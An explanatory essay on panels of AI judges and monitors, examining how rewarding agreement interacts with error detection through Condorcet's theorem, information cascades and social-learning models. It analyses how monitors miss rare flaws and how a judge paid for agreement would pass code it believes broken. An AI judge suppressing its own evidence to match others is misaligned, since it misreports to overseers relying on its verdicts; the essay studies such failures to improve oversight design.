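# Rewarding AI Judges and Monitors for Agreement: Error Detection and Herding

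## Agreement and accuracy as separate goals

An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels another system's output, for example by marking a solution "correct" or "flawed" or by picking the better of two replies. A monitor reads the outputs or actions of a system in operation, such as the commands a coding agent runs, and flags the ones that look wrong or dangerous. Developers rely on both because nobody has time to read everything that AI systems now write. The verdicts determine which model looks best on a benchmark and whether a piece of code needs more work. They also shape what models learn, because AI judges increasingly decide which outputs to reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more outputs like the rewarded ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examines this practice for judges that check citations.

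Any one model has blind spots, so developers often have several models, called a panel, judge the same item and then combine their verdicts. Code review is a common example. *The Star Chamber*, a 2026 post on Mozilla.ai's company blog, describes a tool that sends the same code to Claude, GPT and Gemini. By default, the models review it without seeing one another's comments. The tool then sorts the problems by how many models raised them, putting those raised by all three at the top and those raised by only one in a separate category, as possible insights or possible noise. The developer once ran the tool on its own code, in a mode where the models also saw anonymous summaries of one another's remarks. All three correctly warned that secret access keys might leak into the logs, and two correctly noticed that a single hanging call could block a review forever.

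Ranking by agreement worked well there, but the same developer reports that a lone finding is sometimes the most valuable one. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* (2026) describes an example from a panel of four models, each from a different lab. One change to the company's software contained two bugs, and only one reviewer caught each. Claude alone saw that the code let users submit several images to a service that accepts only one. Ranking by votes would have put both bugs at the bottom of the list. The reviewers still reported them because nothing in the set-up gave a reviewer a reason to keep quiet about a problem the others had missed.

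### Four uses of agreement

"Agreement" does several jobs in this work, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Agreement is most familiar as a voting rule. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models grade each assertion and the majority decides, so that one unusually strict judge cannot skew the result. But a majority can also overrule a correct verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) looks at fact-checking items where the evidence conflicts and the right verdict is to report the conflict. In one dataset, a panel of three judges wrongly took a side on 27 such items. All three judges made the mistake on 14 of them, while on the other 13 one judge reported the conflict but was outvoted two to one.

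Agreement is also reported as a measure of reliability. The usual formula, given in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), divides the number of pairs of judges with matching verdicts by the total number of pairs. A unanimous panel of three scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3; the book treats the unanimous verdict as high-confidence and the split as medium-confidence. Many developers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. Both measure consistency between judges. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to using such measures to choose a judge when true answers are available, because the aim then is to find out how often the judge is right.

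Consistency is evidence of correctness, but weaker evidence than its users tend to assume. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question in every run. The rank correlation between how often a model repeated its majority answer and whether that answer was right was positive in every condition, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put financial questions to the newer GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in several altered forms. Keeping only the consistent answers cut the error rate by about a third, but 60% of all the wrong answers were among those kept. Both studies mostly measure a model's agreement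 with itself, so they offer only indirect evidence about panels.

A designer can also use agreement to weight each judge. If the true answers are known, the designer can give more weight to the more accurate judges. Otherwise, statistical methods such as the Dawid–Skene model estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of all the verdicts, and a judge that often disagrees with the rest tends to lose influence. This kind of weighted voting is the best possible rule if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer, a condition that *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) calls often implausible for AI judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* advises selecting judges with high pairwise agreement, which is an extreme form of weighting that gives dissenters a weight of zero.

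Finally, agreement can be the reward itself. Judges are ordinarily trained with an accuracy payoff. In the standard version in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the known correct label and 0 otherwise. Replacing the known label with other models' verdicts gives a coordination payoff, which rises as more of them give the same verdict as the judge, whether or not it is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a reward of this type on a model that solves problems. Training the model to match the consensus of other models raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for training on the true answers and 1.5 for training it to match its own majority answer.

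Some rewards fall between agreement and accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges receive rewards for matching the scores of one stronger model, which the experimenters treat as correct. This is formally a reward for accuracy, but it only rewards actual accuracy to the extent that the stronger model scores correctly.

Only the reward is a coordination payoff in the strict sense. A voting rule, a statistic or a weight operates on verdicts that the judges have already given, and a judge that cares only about getting its own verdict right has no reason to answer differently because of them. A reward changes which answer is best for the judge. (The line blurs over time. A developer who keeps replacing the judges that disagree will end up with a panel of judges that agree, much as if agreement had paid.)

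### The payoff

Call the unknown fact that a verdict should match the state: the code has a bug, or it doesn't. Each judge has a private signal about the state, meaning the evidence from its own inspection. A payoff that mixes the two goals is then

payoff = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × agreement

where accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the state and 0 if not, and agreement is the share of the other judges who gave the same verdict. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on agreement. At λ = 0 the judge gains only by being right. At λ = 1 the state has dropped out altogether, and a panel that calls every program flawless collects full marks.

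When λ is between 0 and 1, a judge's best verdict depends on what it expects the other judges to do. Suppose one judge on a panel of three puts the chance of a bug at 80% but expects both of the others to pass the code. With λ = 0, reporting the bug earns 0.8 on average and passing the code earns 0.2. With λ = 0.5, reporting earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and passing earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so the judge does better by passing code it thinks is probably broken. Passing becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 0.375. If the judge expected the others to report the bug too, any positive λ would strengthen its incentive to report.

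The form comes from economics. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large population in which each agent picks a number and is penalized for its distance from the state, with weight 1 − r, and from everyone else's choices, with weight r. The agreement part of the payoff is zero-sum, so one agent's gain from guessing the others well is another's loss. Society as a whole therefore benefits only from accuracy, as does someone who runs a panel of judges and has no use for agreement itself. Song (2015), in *Social Learning with Coordination Motives*, uses yes-or-no actions and a more general payoff, which only has to rise when the action matches the state and when more members of the agent's group take it. Song also assumes that in a large enough group, an agent gets a higher payoff from being wrong with everyone else than from being right alone. In the formula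 above, where agreement is a share and does not grow with the panel, a λ above one half has the same effect. A unanimous wrong verdict can then persist even if every judge knows the truth, because the first judge to dissent would be worse off.

### What a panel gains from independence

The case for using several judges instead of one rests on a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose a group decides between two options by majority vote, and each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. Suppose also that correctness is independent across voters, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Then, for groups with an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right rises with group size and approaches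 1.

If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. With three such judges, the figure is 78%. If eight of the nine judges copied the first, the panel would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Judges usually lose independence in ways other than copying one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes, voters who never communicate still err together if the same thing misleads them. An incorrect code comment such as "input already checked" may mislead every reviewer that reads it. Suppose shared circumstances make each judge more likely to be right than wrong on 85% of items, and more likely to be wrong than right on the other 15%. Even an enormous panel of otherwise independent judges is then right about 85% of the time, and adding judges makes an error more likely on the misleading items.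 *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

A coordination payoff bears directly on the independence condition because it gives each judge a reason to base its verdict partly on what it expects the others to say. This dependence would add to any that already comes from shared training and evidence.

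### When errors are rare

Condorcet's theorem is about overall accuracy, which is a poor guide for judges whose job is to find faults, because most of what a monitor sees is fine. Two other numbers describe a monitor's work better. Sensitivity is the share of flawed items it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags.

Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which contain a violation. The last row of the table adds a judge that never flags anything.

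| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 133 | 85% |
| B | 47 | 69 | 90% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The judge that never flags anything has the highest accuracy, even though it is useless. Collot and colleagues recommend ranking judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. Judge A scores 0.61, judge B scores 0.49 and the judge that never flags scores 0. J weights the two rates equally, which suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. Someone guarding against a catastrophic failure might accept many more false alarms for each extra catch, while someone with only two hours a day to read alerts might accept fewer.

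Majority voting can raise accuracy while catching fewer flaws. Suppose one item in twenty is flawed, and nine independent judges each have a sensitivity of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A single judge is right about 92% of the time. The majority is right about 96% of the time, because five judges almost never raise a false alarm on the same item. But the majority catches only 27% of the flaws, compared with 40% for a single judge. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, since a judge that is right more often than not overall may still be wrong more often than not on the flawed items. Measuring agreement doesn't reveal the problem either, because judges that never flag anything agree perfectly.

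### Pooling or suppression

One hypothesis is that rewarding a panel's members for agreeing leads them to gather and share information. Agents who want to act alike have a common interest in sharing what they know, because better information helps the whole group settle on the right action. For the same reason, each has more reason to observe others, even when this takes effort or money. Song adds that a group whose members want to match one another can settle on following its own fresh evidence, where an agent concerned only with accuracy would have followed the crowd. The group's choice then gives later groups new information. Song shows that, under suitable conditions, the population ends up choosing correctly with a probability arbitrarily close to one.

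The rival hypothesis is that rewarding agreement suppresses dissent. In Morris and Shin's model, every agent sees one public signal and one private signal. If the two are equally precise, an agent that cares only about accuracy gives each a weight of one half. When r, the weight an agent places on matching others, is 0.5, the weight on the private signal falls to one third, and when r is 0.8, it falls to one sixth. This shift is rational because the public signal is the better guide to what others will do, but it means that any error in that signal has a larger effect on every agent at once. In the extreme case, called herding, agents follow the others and their own evidence no longer affects what they do.

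Both hypotheses predict that rewarding agreement will increase it, so researchers cannot use a rise in agreement to tell them apart. They can instead measure how often the judges are right on items with known answers, and especially how many of the rare flaws the judges still report.

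## Learning from earlier verdicts when only accuracy pays

Agents can all settle on a wrong answer even when nothing rewards them for agreeing. This can happen when λ is zero, so that each agent gains only by being right, and the agents act one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones did. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that rational agents in this position may soon stop using their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed.

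### A cascade with 70% signals

Suppose a program is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and judges examine it in turn. Each judge has a private signal that is correct with probability 0.7, and the signals are independent given the truth. Each judge also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them, and gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right. If both are equally likely, the judge follows its own signal.

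The first judge reports its signal. The second judge knows this, so it can use both that signal and its own. Its verdict also reveals its own signal, because it repeats the first verdict if the two signals match and follows its own signal if they conflict and cancel out.

Suppose both have said "sound". The third judge counts two signals for "sound", so even if its own evidence points to a flaw, the program is sound with probability 0.7. It therefore says "sound" whatever it has found. The fourth judge knows this, so it learns nothing from the third verdict and faces the same choice, as does every later judge. Economists call this an information cascade, and it is herding in the sense defined earlier. If the first two judges disagree, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first, so a cascade begins as soon as one verdict leads by two.

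In each fresh pair, both judges are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. Splits only delay the herd, so the probability that it is eventually wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. On average, only three or four judges act on their own evidence before the herd starts. If judges could see one another's signals instead of only the verdicts, later judges would become almost certain of the truth.

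A hundred unanimous verdicts may thus contain no more evidence than the first two, and the order in which signals arrive is a matter of luck. If the first two judges get "sound" signals and the next two get "flawed" ones, every judge says "sound". Reversing the order makes every judge say "flawed". The herd is also fragile, because so little evidence supports it. One new piece of public evidence against it, as reliable as a single judge's signal, is enough to make the next judge use its own signal again.

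How much voting in sequence harms a panel depends on the panel's size. With three judges, the majority is right 78% of the time whether they vote blind or in sequence, since the third vote can't overturn two that match. But a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence when the judges vote in sequence. Three blind judges agree on 37% of programs and are right on 93% of those, whereas three judges in sequence agree on 58% and are right on 84% of those. With nine judges, the majority is right about 84% of the time in sequence, compared with 90% for a blind vote. The ninth judge in the sequence is also right 84% of the time and would manage only 70% alone, so looking at earlier verdicts benefits that judge even though the panel loses the evidence it would have added.

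Making one judge more accurate can worsen herding. If the first judge is right 75% of the time and the rest 70%, the second judge copies the first even when its own signal disagrees, and so does every later judge. Long-run accuracy falls from 84% to 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues point to an old remedy. Judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior members spoke before they knew what senior members thought.

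Finer-grained verdicts also help if the payoff rewards them. A judge that reports a probability and is penalized by the square of its distance from the truth will adjust its report slightly whenever its evidence changes slightly. Later judges can then work out that evidence from the report, so no cascade forms. In Banerjee's model, by contrast, agents choose any number between 0 and 1 but are rewarded only for matching the true state exactly. Because a near miss gets nothing, agents copy one another's choices outright, and wrong cascades return.

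All of this assumes that flawed and sound programs are equally common. If only one program in twenty is flawed, a signal of a flaw that is right 70% of the time raises the chance of a flaw to just 11%, so a judge rewarded only for accuracy still says "sound". The cascade therefore starts with the first judge, and its verdicts are 95% accurate but miss every flawed program.

### How strong a single signal can be

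In the example, no judge has evidence that is more than 70% accurate, so two matching verdicts outweigh anything it could find. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when signals vary in strength. Private beliefs are bounded if there is a limit, short of certainty, on how confident a single signal can make an agent, and unbounded if a signal can, even if only rarely, bring an agent arbitrarily close to certainty in either direction.

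The rest of this section uses two cases. In both, a judge inspects the program and then assigns a probability that it is flawed. In the bounded case, every probability from 25% to 75% is equally common. In the unbounded case, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, so about one judge in fifty is at least 99% sure one way or the other.

When there are two possible states and judges see every earlier verdict, the probability of a correct verdict approaches one (asymptotic learning) if and only if private beliefs are unbounded. Suppose private beliefs are unbounded, but the belief an outsider could form from the verdicts alone levelled off at, say, 90%. Some later judges would still have signals strong enough to overturn it, so each new verdict would carry some information, whether or not it followed the crowd. An endless supply of such verdicts would push the belief past 90%, so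 it could not have levelled off there.

In the bounded case, the argument fails because the outsider's belief approaches 75% (or 25%) without reaching it. Dissent gets rarer so fast that it eventually stops. From then on, all judges give the same verdict, which is wrong a quarter of the time. For anyone relying on the verdicts, the result is the same as in a cascade, although strictly speaking no cascade ever starts, since each judge would still dissent on a strong enough signal.

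Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that no data could distinguish extremely rare decisive signals from none at all, and they treat the choice between the two assumptions as one of convenience. Code review suggests that real judges may face a mix of the two cases. A reviewer may find an input that crashes the program, which all but proves a flaw, but no inspection of ordinary length comes as close to proving that there is none. By the logic above, some later judge would then eventually be able to overturn an incorrect "sound" verdict, while an incorrect "flawed" verdict could last forever.

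The rule also depends on there being only two states. Suppose the program may be sound, slightly flawed or badly flawed, and judges observe its condition with normally distributed noise. No reading can make a judge nearly certain of the middle state, because high readings point to one extreme and low readings to the other. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) shows that agents can still learn the right action if their preferences between actions follow the order of the states. Preferences don't follow that order if, for example, one action is best at both extremes and another in the middle. In such cases, Chen (2026) finds in *Herding with Multiple States* that the starting belief can determine whether agents learn or herd, which it never does with two states.

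Smith and Sørensen show that learning can also stop without a herd forming. If agents want different things, for example because some mind false alarms more than others do, their beliefs may settle at a point where past actions no longer teach them anything. The two kinds of agent then continue to split between the two actions indefinitely. Members of a panel may therefore keep disagreeing after they have stopped learning from one another.

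### Who sees whom

Few agents see everything that came before. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) allows any pattern of observation, fixed or random, as long as it is exogenous, meaning that agents don't choose whom they observe. Its central condition, expanding observations, concerns how recent an agent's sources are. For any number K, the probability that an agent sees nobody after the first K agents must shrink to zero for agents further and further down the line. If this fails, some finite group supplies all the social information that infinitely many later agents get, and learning fails however good the private signals are. If the condition holds and private beliefs are unbounded, agents learn.

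| Network | Each agent sees | Expanding observations? | Learning, unbounded beliefs | Learning, bounded beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | every earlier agent | yes | yes | no |
| Line | the agent just before | yes | yes | no |
| Star | only the first agent | no | no | no |

The result for the line is surprising because seeing a single earlier verdict is enough for the error rate to keep falling toward zero. In the unbounded case described above, the first judge errs 25% of the time. The second copies the first's verdict unless its own evidence for the opposite verdict is stronger than 75%, and errs 19% of the time. If one judge's error rate is e, the next judge's is e(1 − e), which gives about 7% for the tenth judge and 0.9% for the hundredth. In the star, every judge after the first errs 19% of the time, because they all correct the first judge's verdict and not each other's.

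Eventual learning can still be very slow. Error rates in this line fall roughly like 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite, so the expected number of wrong verdicts is infinite even though the actual number is finite with certainty. The same is true when judges see every earlier verdict. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) shows that a planner could not do better by choosing what each judge sees, for a broad class of unbounded signals that includes this one. Precise information about earlier verdicts makes a judge rely on them, so its own verdict reveals little, while vague information makes its verdict more revealing but also more often wrong.

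Payments can help when they go to agents who contradict the crowd. Such a subsidy makes agents more willing to act on contrary evidence, and it makes their verdicts more informative when they turn down the money and agree with the crowd. The planner must be willing to offer substantial sums to infinitely many agents, but Brandl and colleagues show that the amount actually paid out can be kept as small as the planner likes. A coordination payoff instead rewards agents for agreeing with the crowd.

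Even with bounded beliefs, agents in one kind of network can avoid getting stuck in a wrong herd. Acemoglu and colleagues let each agent see all earlier actions, except that with a small probability it acts blind, seeing none of them and relying on its own signal. If that probability falls to zero slowly enough, say as 1/n for the nth agent, later agents have infinitely many blind verdicts to learn from, but blind agents become so rare that a typical agent's accuracy still approaches one. The blind agents must be chosen at random. If everyone knew that exactly the agents in prime-numbered positions acted blind, those agents would keep making mistakes at the same rate forever, so the accuracy of the sequence could not converge to one.

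### When looking has a price

Reading other reviews takes time and compute, and a judge that is already confident may skip it. Observation is then the judge's choice. In Song's (2015) *Social Learning with Endogenous Network Formation*, each agent sees its own signal first and then decides whether to look at earlier actions. An agent that looks chooses which actions to see, up to a maximum number. A right action earns 1 and looking subtracts c, so c = 0.1 means that looking takes away a tenth of what a right action earns.

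An agent that is 95% sure can gain at most 0.05 by looking at earlier verdicts, so it won't look if the deduction for looking, c, is larger than that. Some agents therefore always act alone, and some of them are wrong, which rules out full asymptotic learning. At best, everyone who does look ends up right, which Song calls maximal learning. In the unbounded case, agents stop looking once their confidence exceeds 1 − c, and the mistakes of those who don't look make up c² of all verdicts. At c = 0.1, accuracy can reach 99%.

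Song's main theorem says when agents reach this ceiling if private beliefs are strong relative to the cost, meaning that the agents with the best signals would refuse to pay c even to be told the truth. Maximal learning then occurs if and only if the number of earlier actions an agent can look at grows without limit along the sequence. This condition is far more demanding than expanding observations. When looking is free, one recent predecessor is enough because errors shrink from each agent to the next. When looking is costly, even late agents have some fixed chance of having acted without looking and been wrong. Any limited set of actions can therefore mislead, and the mistakes average out only if the set keeps growing.

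The line shows the difference. If agents can look at only one predecessor and c = 0.1, long-run accuracy in the unbounded case is 90%, compared with the ceiling of 99% and with 100% when looking is free. (Song's working paper prints 1 − 4c² for the line, or 96%, but its two equilibrium conditions solve to 1 − c.)

The cost of looking has only done harm so far, but it can help in the bounded case, because the judges who decline to look keep adding new evidence. When looking is free and everyone sees every earlier verdict, the judges end up 75% accurate, as above. If looking costs 0.3, the fifth of the judges whose confidence exceeds 70% won't look. They follow their own signals, so their verdicts remain informative however long the sequence gets. By Song's theorem, the other four fifths eventually find the truth by looking. Overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 72.5% = 94.5%.

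The judges themselves don't gain from this, since they average about 0.71 each after paying for their observations, compared with 0.75 when observation was free. The higher accuracy benefits whoever uses the verdicts. It also depends on the cost of observing. Below 0.25, even the most confident judge would pay to learn the truth, and the theorem no longer applies. Song proves that for any bounded signals of the kind studied, some range of costs gives higher long-run accuracy than free observation.

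Two changes to the set-up alter these results. If each additional verdict has a cost, agents look at only a finite number of them, and learning falls short of the ceiling. If agents must decide whether to look at earlier verdicts before they examine the item, they can't opt out because their own signal is strong. With unbounded beliefs, full asymptotic learning then returns, even if each agent can see only a few others, provided the cost is low enough for some agent to start looking.

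### Agents that keep watching one another

Each of these agents acts only once. Judges that exchange verdicts over several rounds might do better, since they can correct themselves. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) studies agents who receive a new private signal in every period and see what their neighbours did in the previous period. The probability that an agent makes a mistake falls roughly as e^(−rt), where t is the number of periods and r is the agent's learning rate.

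If each signal is right 75% of the time, an agent working alone learns at a rate of r ≈ 0.144. When n agents see one another's signals, each learns n times as fast. When they see only one another's actions, at least one agent learns no faster than (2p − 1) log(p/(1 − p)), however many agents there are, where p is the probability that a signal is right. At p = 0.75, that limit is about 0.549. Four agents who share their signals each reach 0.576, so they all learn faster than the slowest member of any network that shares only actions.

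The limit holds for any strategies, including ones a designer imposes, so selfishness isn't the cause. If the agents are to be wrong only very rarely when the program is sound, each must stick with "sound" while all its neighbours do, even against a good deal of its own evidence. But if they are all that reluctant to dissent, there is some chance they will stay on "sound" forever when the program is flawed. Rational agents in a network where information can travel from anyone to anyone all learn at the same rate, so the limit on the slowest agent applies to all of them.

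Brandl generously assumes that agents get new, independent evidence every period. A judge that rereads the same program in each round of a discussion gets much less of it.

Some of the agents can still avoid the barrier. Suppose half of them report only their latest signal and ignore everyone else, while the other half read those reports and answer as accurately as they can. The readers then learn at a rate that grows in proportion to the size of the network. The reporters never improve, and are still right 75% of the time in the thousandth period.

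## How a reward for agreement can improve learning

Agents that act on their own evidence give later agents more information, but they usually make more mistakes themselves. An agent that cares only about its own accuracy and can freely see earlier verdicts has no reason to accept those extra mistakes. In Song's model of coordination motives, a reward for agreement can keep every agent in a group acting on its own evidence.

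### Panels that review in turn

Suppose a program is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and a new panel of judges reviews it in each period. (Song calls the panel a community and lets its size vary at random.) The members share one signal that nobody else sees, and they all see the same verdicts from earlier panels. Then they give their verdicts simultaneously. Each member could have a separate signal, as long as the members pool them before deciding. Code reviewers that work blind don't pool their signals. Song and Zhang found in a 2020 version of the model that members who keep their signals to themselves can herd under the same payoff.

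A member's payoff is u(θ, a, m), where θ is the state, a is the member's verdict and m is the number of members who give that verdict, including the member itself. The payoff rises with m, and for any given m it is higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one. The payoff is symmetric between the two states. If m is large enough, being wrong with m − 1 other members gives a higher payoff than being right alone.

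Members are rewarded for agreeing with judges on their own panel but not with earlier panels, so they use earlier verdicts only as evidence about the program. Song's example is a group of college friends on the same phone plan who are choosing between two smartphones. They want to have the same model because that makes it easier to interact. Strangers' earlier purchases matter to them only as evidence of which phone is better.

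### Why a panel is always unanimous

In an equilibrium, no member can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Suppose each member receives 1 for a correct verdict, plus 0.2 for every member who gives the same verdict, including itself. All five members of a panel think the program has a 70% chance of being flawed, but three say "flawed" and two say "sound". A member who says "sound" expects 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. It would expect 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 if it switched, so this split is not an equilibrium.

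No split can last under any payoff of this kind. All members have the same evidence, so they agree on how likely the program is to be flawed. If the members who say "flawed" are content, then "flawed" pays them at least as much as joining the "sound" side would. A "sound" member who switched would do better still, because it would make the "flawed" side one larger than it is now. So that member would switch. (Song sets aside equilibria in which members choose their verdicts partly at random.)

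However, a panel can be unanimous without choosing the likelier verdict. If all six members are wrong, each earns 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, the same as a member who is right alone (1 + 0.2 = 1.2). Six members can therefore settle on "sound" even when almost certain the program is flawed, since none would gain by dissenting. A smaller panel can settle on a verdict only if that verdict has some minimum chance of being right.

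| Panel size | Lowest chance of being right at which a unanimous verdict can hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 6 or more | no minimum |

A reward for agreement can improve learning, though it may seem to make herding worse by giving each member an extra reason to ignore its evidence and go along with the others. A panel rewarded this way can settle on any verdict, including the one its own signal supports, even when the earlier verdicts point the other way.

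### Following the signal against the record

Song's first theorem uses this freedom. It applies when observation is exogenous, whether private beliefs are bounded or unbounded, but matters most when they are bounded. In the earlier example, where a signal can make a judge at most 75% sure, judges who act one at a time and see every previous verdict end up 75% accurate.

Panels of six now take their place, with the payoff above. Each panel follows a rule. If its signal is among the strongest 10%, which here means the signal alone makes the panel more than 72.5% sure, every member gives the verdict the signal supports. Otherwise, every member ignores the signal and gives the verdict that the record of earlier panels supports.

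The rule sometimes leaves the panel worse off. Suppose the record alone would make the members 99% sure that the program is sound, while their signal alone would make them 74% sure that it is flawed. Together, the record and the signal imply a 97% chance that the program is sound. The rule still requires all six members to say "flawed", and each expects a reward of 0.03 + 1.2 = 1.23. A member who said "sound" alone would expect 0.97 + 0.2 = 1.17, so no member gains by breaking the rule alone. If all six said "sound", each would expect 2.17.

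Later panels benefit because the verdicts keep adding new evidence. While the record favours "sound", about 2.6% of panels say "flawed" if the program is sound, compared with 7.4% if it is flawed. These rates don't fall as the record gets longer, whereas dissent becomes rarer and eventually stops when judges act alone on bounded signals. One "flawed" verdict from a panel carries as much weight as about twenty "sound" ones, because most panels that say "sound" are only following the record. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, dissent also deserves extra weight when some agents are much better informed than others, because an agent that rejects what two others have accepted is probably one of the well-informed ones.

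A wrong record therefore can't last forever. Suppose the accuracy of someone who reads the record levelled off below 100%. The reader can't often be both wrong and nearly certain, because someone who is correctly 99% sure is wrong only 1% of the time. Most of the remaining errors would therefore come with some real doubt, and a long enough run of opposing verdicts would correct them. Such a run is more likely when the reader is wrong than when they are right, so reading further would raise accuracy by at least some fixed amount, and accuracy could not have levelled off.

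Anyone who reads the record and cares only about accuracy is eventually almost certain to be right, a result Song calls truth-telling observation. The panels do slightly worse, because one in ten still follows its own signal and is right only about 74% of the time. Their long-run accuracy is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 74%, or about 97%. Someone who uses the verdicts would therefore do better to rely on the whole record than on the latest panel.

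If panels follow only the strongest 1% of signals, accuracy rises to 99.7%. Under the theorem, accuracy can come as close to 100% as desired, as long as the share of panels that follow their signals stays above zero. The theorem does not guarantee how quickly panels reach that accuracy. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% makes dissent about ten times rarer, so later panels need roughly ten times as many verdicts to become equally sure.

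Large panels need only have some chance of appearing in each period, and smaller ones simply give the more likely verdict. The theorem also requires two conditions on what each panel sees. The first, expanding observations, is that panels don't keep relying on the same few early sources. The second, which Song calls infinite complete observations, applies to an infinite series of panels within the sequence. The number of verdicts seen must grow without limit from panel to panel in this series, and whenever one of these panels sees another panel's verdict, it must also see everything that other panel could have seen.

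The second condition is needed because how much a verdict reveals about a panel's own signal depends on the record the panel saw. A verdict of "sound" reveals a strong signal if the record favoured "flawed", but very little if the record already favoured "sound". A later panel that doesn't know which record its predecessor saw can't tell these cases apart. The conditions hold if every panel sees all earlier verdicts. They fail in a line, where each panel sees only the previous panel's verdict, and panels of any size can then herd on the wrong verdict.

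With unbounded beliefs, panels of any size, including single judges, can reach full asymptotic learning without a payoff for agreement if observations are expanding.

### How much sacrifice is worthwhile

The theorem concerns only how accurate panels are in the distant future, so it doesn't count the losses the rule causes earlier. Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) weigh long-run accuracy against such losses in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*. They ask how a planner would want single agents to act if the planner cared about every agent in the line but gave less weight to later ones.

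In the simplest example, a professor and then a student each choose whether to write a high-brow or a low-brow paper, and each gains by choosing the kind that is actually in fashion. A professor with no interest in the student ignores any private evidence when the initial chance that high-brow is in fashion is below one third, while a professor who cares only about the student does so only when that chance is below one fifth. Between these thresholds, the professor who cares about the student sometimes writes a high-brow paper that will probably fail, because the choice gives the student useful information.

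With many agents, the planner likewise wants each agent to give its own signal more weight than the agent would choose to give it. But when signals are bounded, the planner also wants agents to herd eventually, once the record is so convincing that the mistakes they would make by following their own signals outweigh the value of further evidence. Song's panels never herd completely, because they keep following one strong signal in ten even after the record is almost certainly right.

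Smith and colleagues also design payments that make selfish agents follow the plan. If there are two actions and the planner wants agents to keep learning, an agent earns more when the next agent copies it than when the next agent chooses the other action. The next agent has new evidence, so it is more likely to copy a correct action than a wrong one. Smith and colleagues compare this with how academia rewards authors for citations. The payment rewards agreement with a successor who has looked independently, while Song's payoff rewards agreement among peers who already share the same evidence.

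Agents can also provide this benefit by mistake. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) studies agents that underestimate how good other agents' information is. They give earlier actions too little weight, which makes their own choices worse but more informative to others. Long-run outcomes improve if the underestimate is mild, but get worse if it is large or if agents overestimate one another.

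### Getting someone to look

When looking at the record has a cost, judges with strong signals skip it. In the unbounded case, with a cost of 0.1 and only one earlier verdict available, single judges end up 90% accurate. Song's third theorem shows how panels can do better.

In the equilibrium, one member, say member 1, is supposed to look at a verdict from the previous panel. Whatever member 1 sees, the whole panel sees. If member 1 has looked, everyone gives the verdict that is more likely given the signal and the earlier verdict; otherwise, everyone gives the less likely verdict as punishment. In a panel of six or more, any unanimous verdict can be an equilibrium, so no member could gain by refusing to join in the punishment.

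Suppose the shared signal makes the panel 95% sure. A single judge this sure wouldn't give up 0.1 to look. But if member 1 doesn't look, the panel's verdict will have a 5% chance of being right. Looking raises this to at least 95%, which is worth 0.9 or more, so member 1 looks.

The threat is weakest when the signal is uninformative, because the "less likely" verdict is then right half the time. Even then, looking is worth 0.25 if the previous panel was right 75% of the time. Member 1 therefore looks every time, and the panel never has to carry out the threat. Error rates then fall toward zero, as they did in the line with free observation, and long-run accuracy rises from 90% to 100%.

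The general theorem requires unbounded beliefs, a cost below some cutoff, and panels that are all large enough for that cost. It still holds if each additional verdict costs more to see, because seeing one recent verdict is enough.

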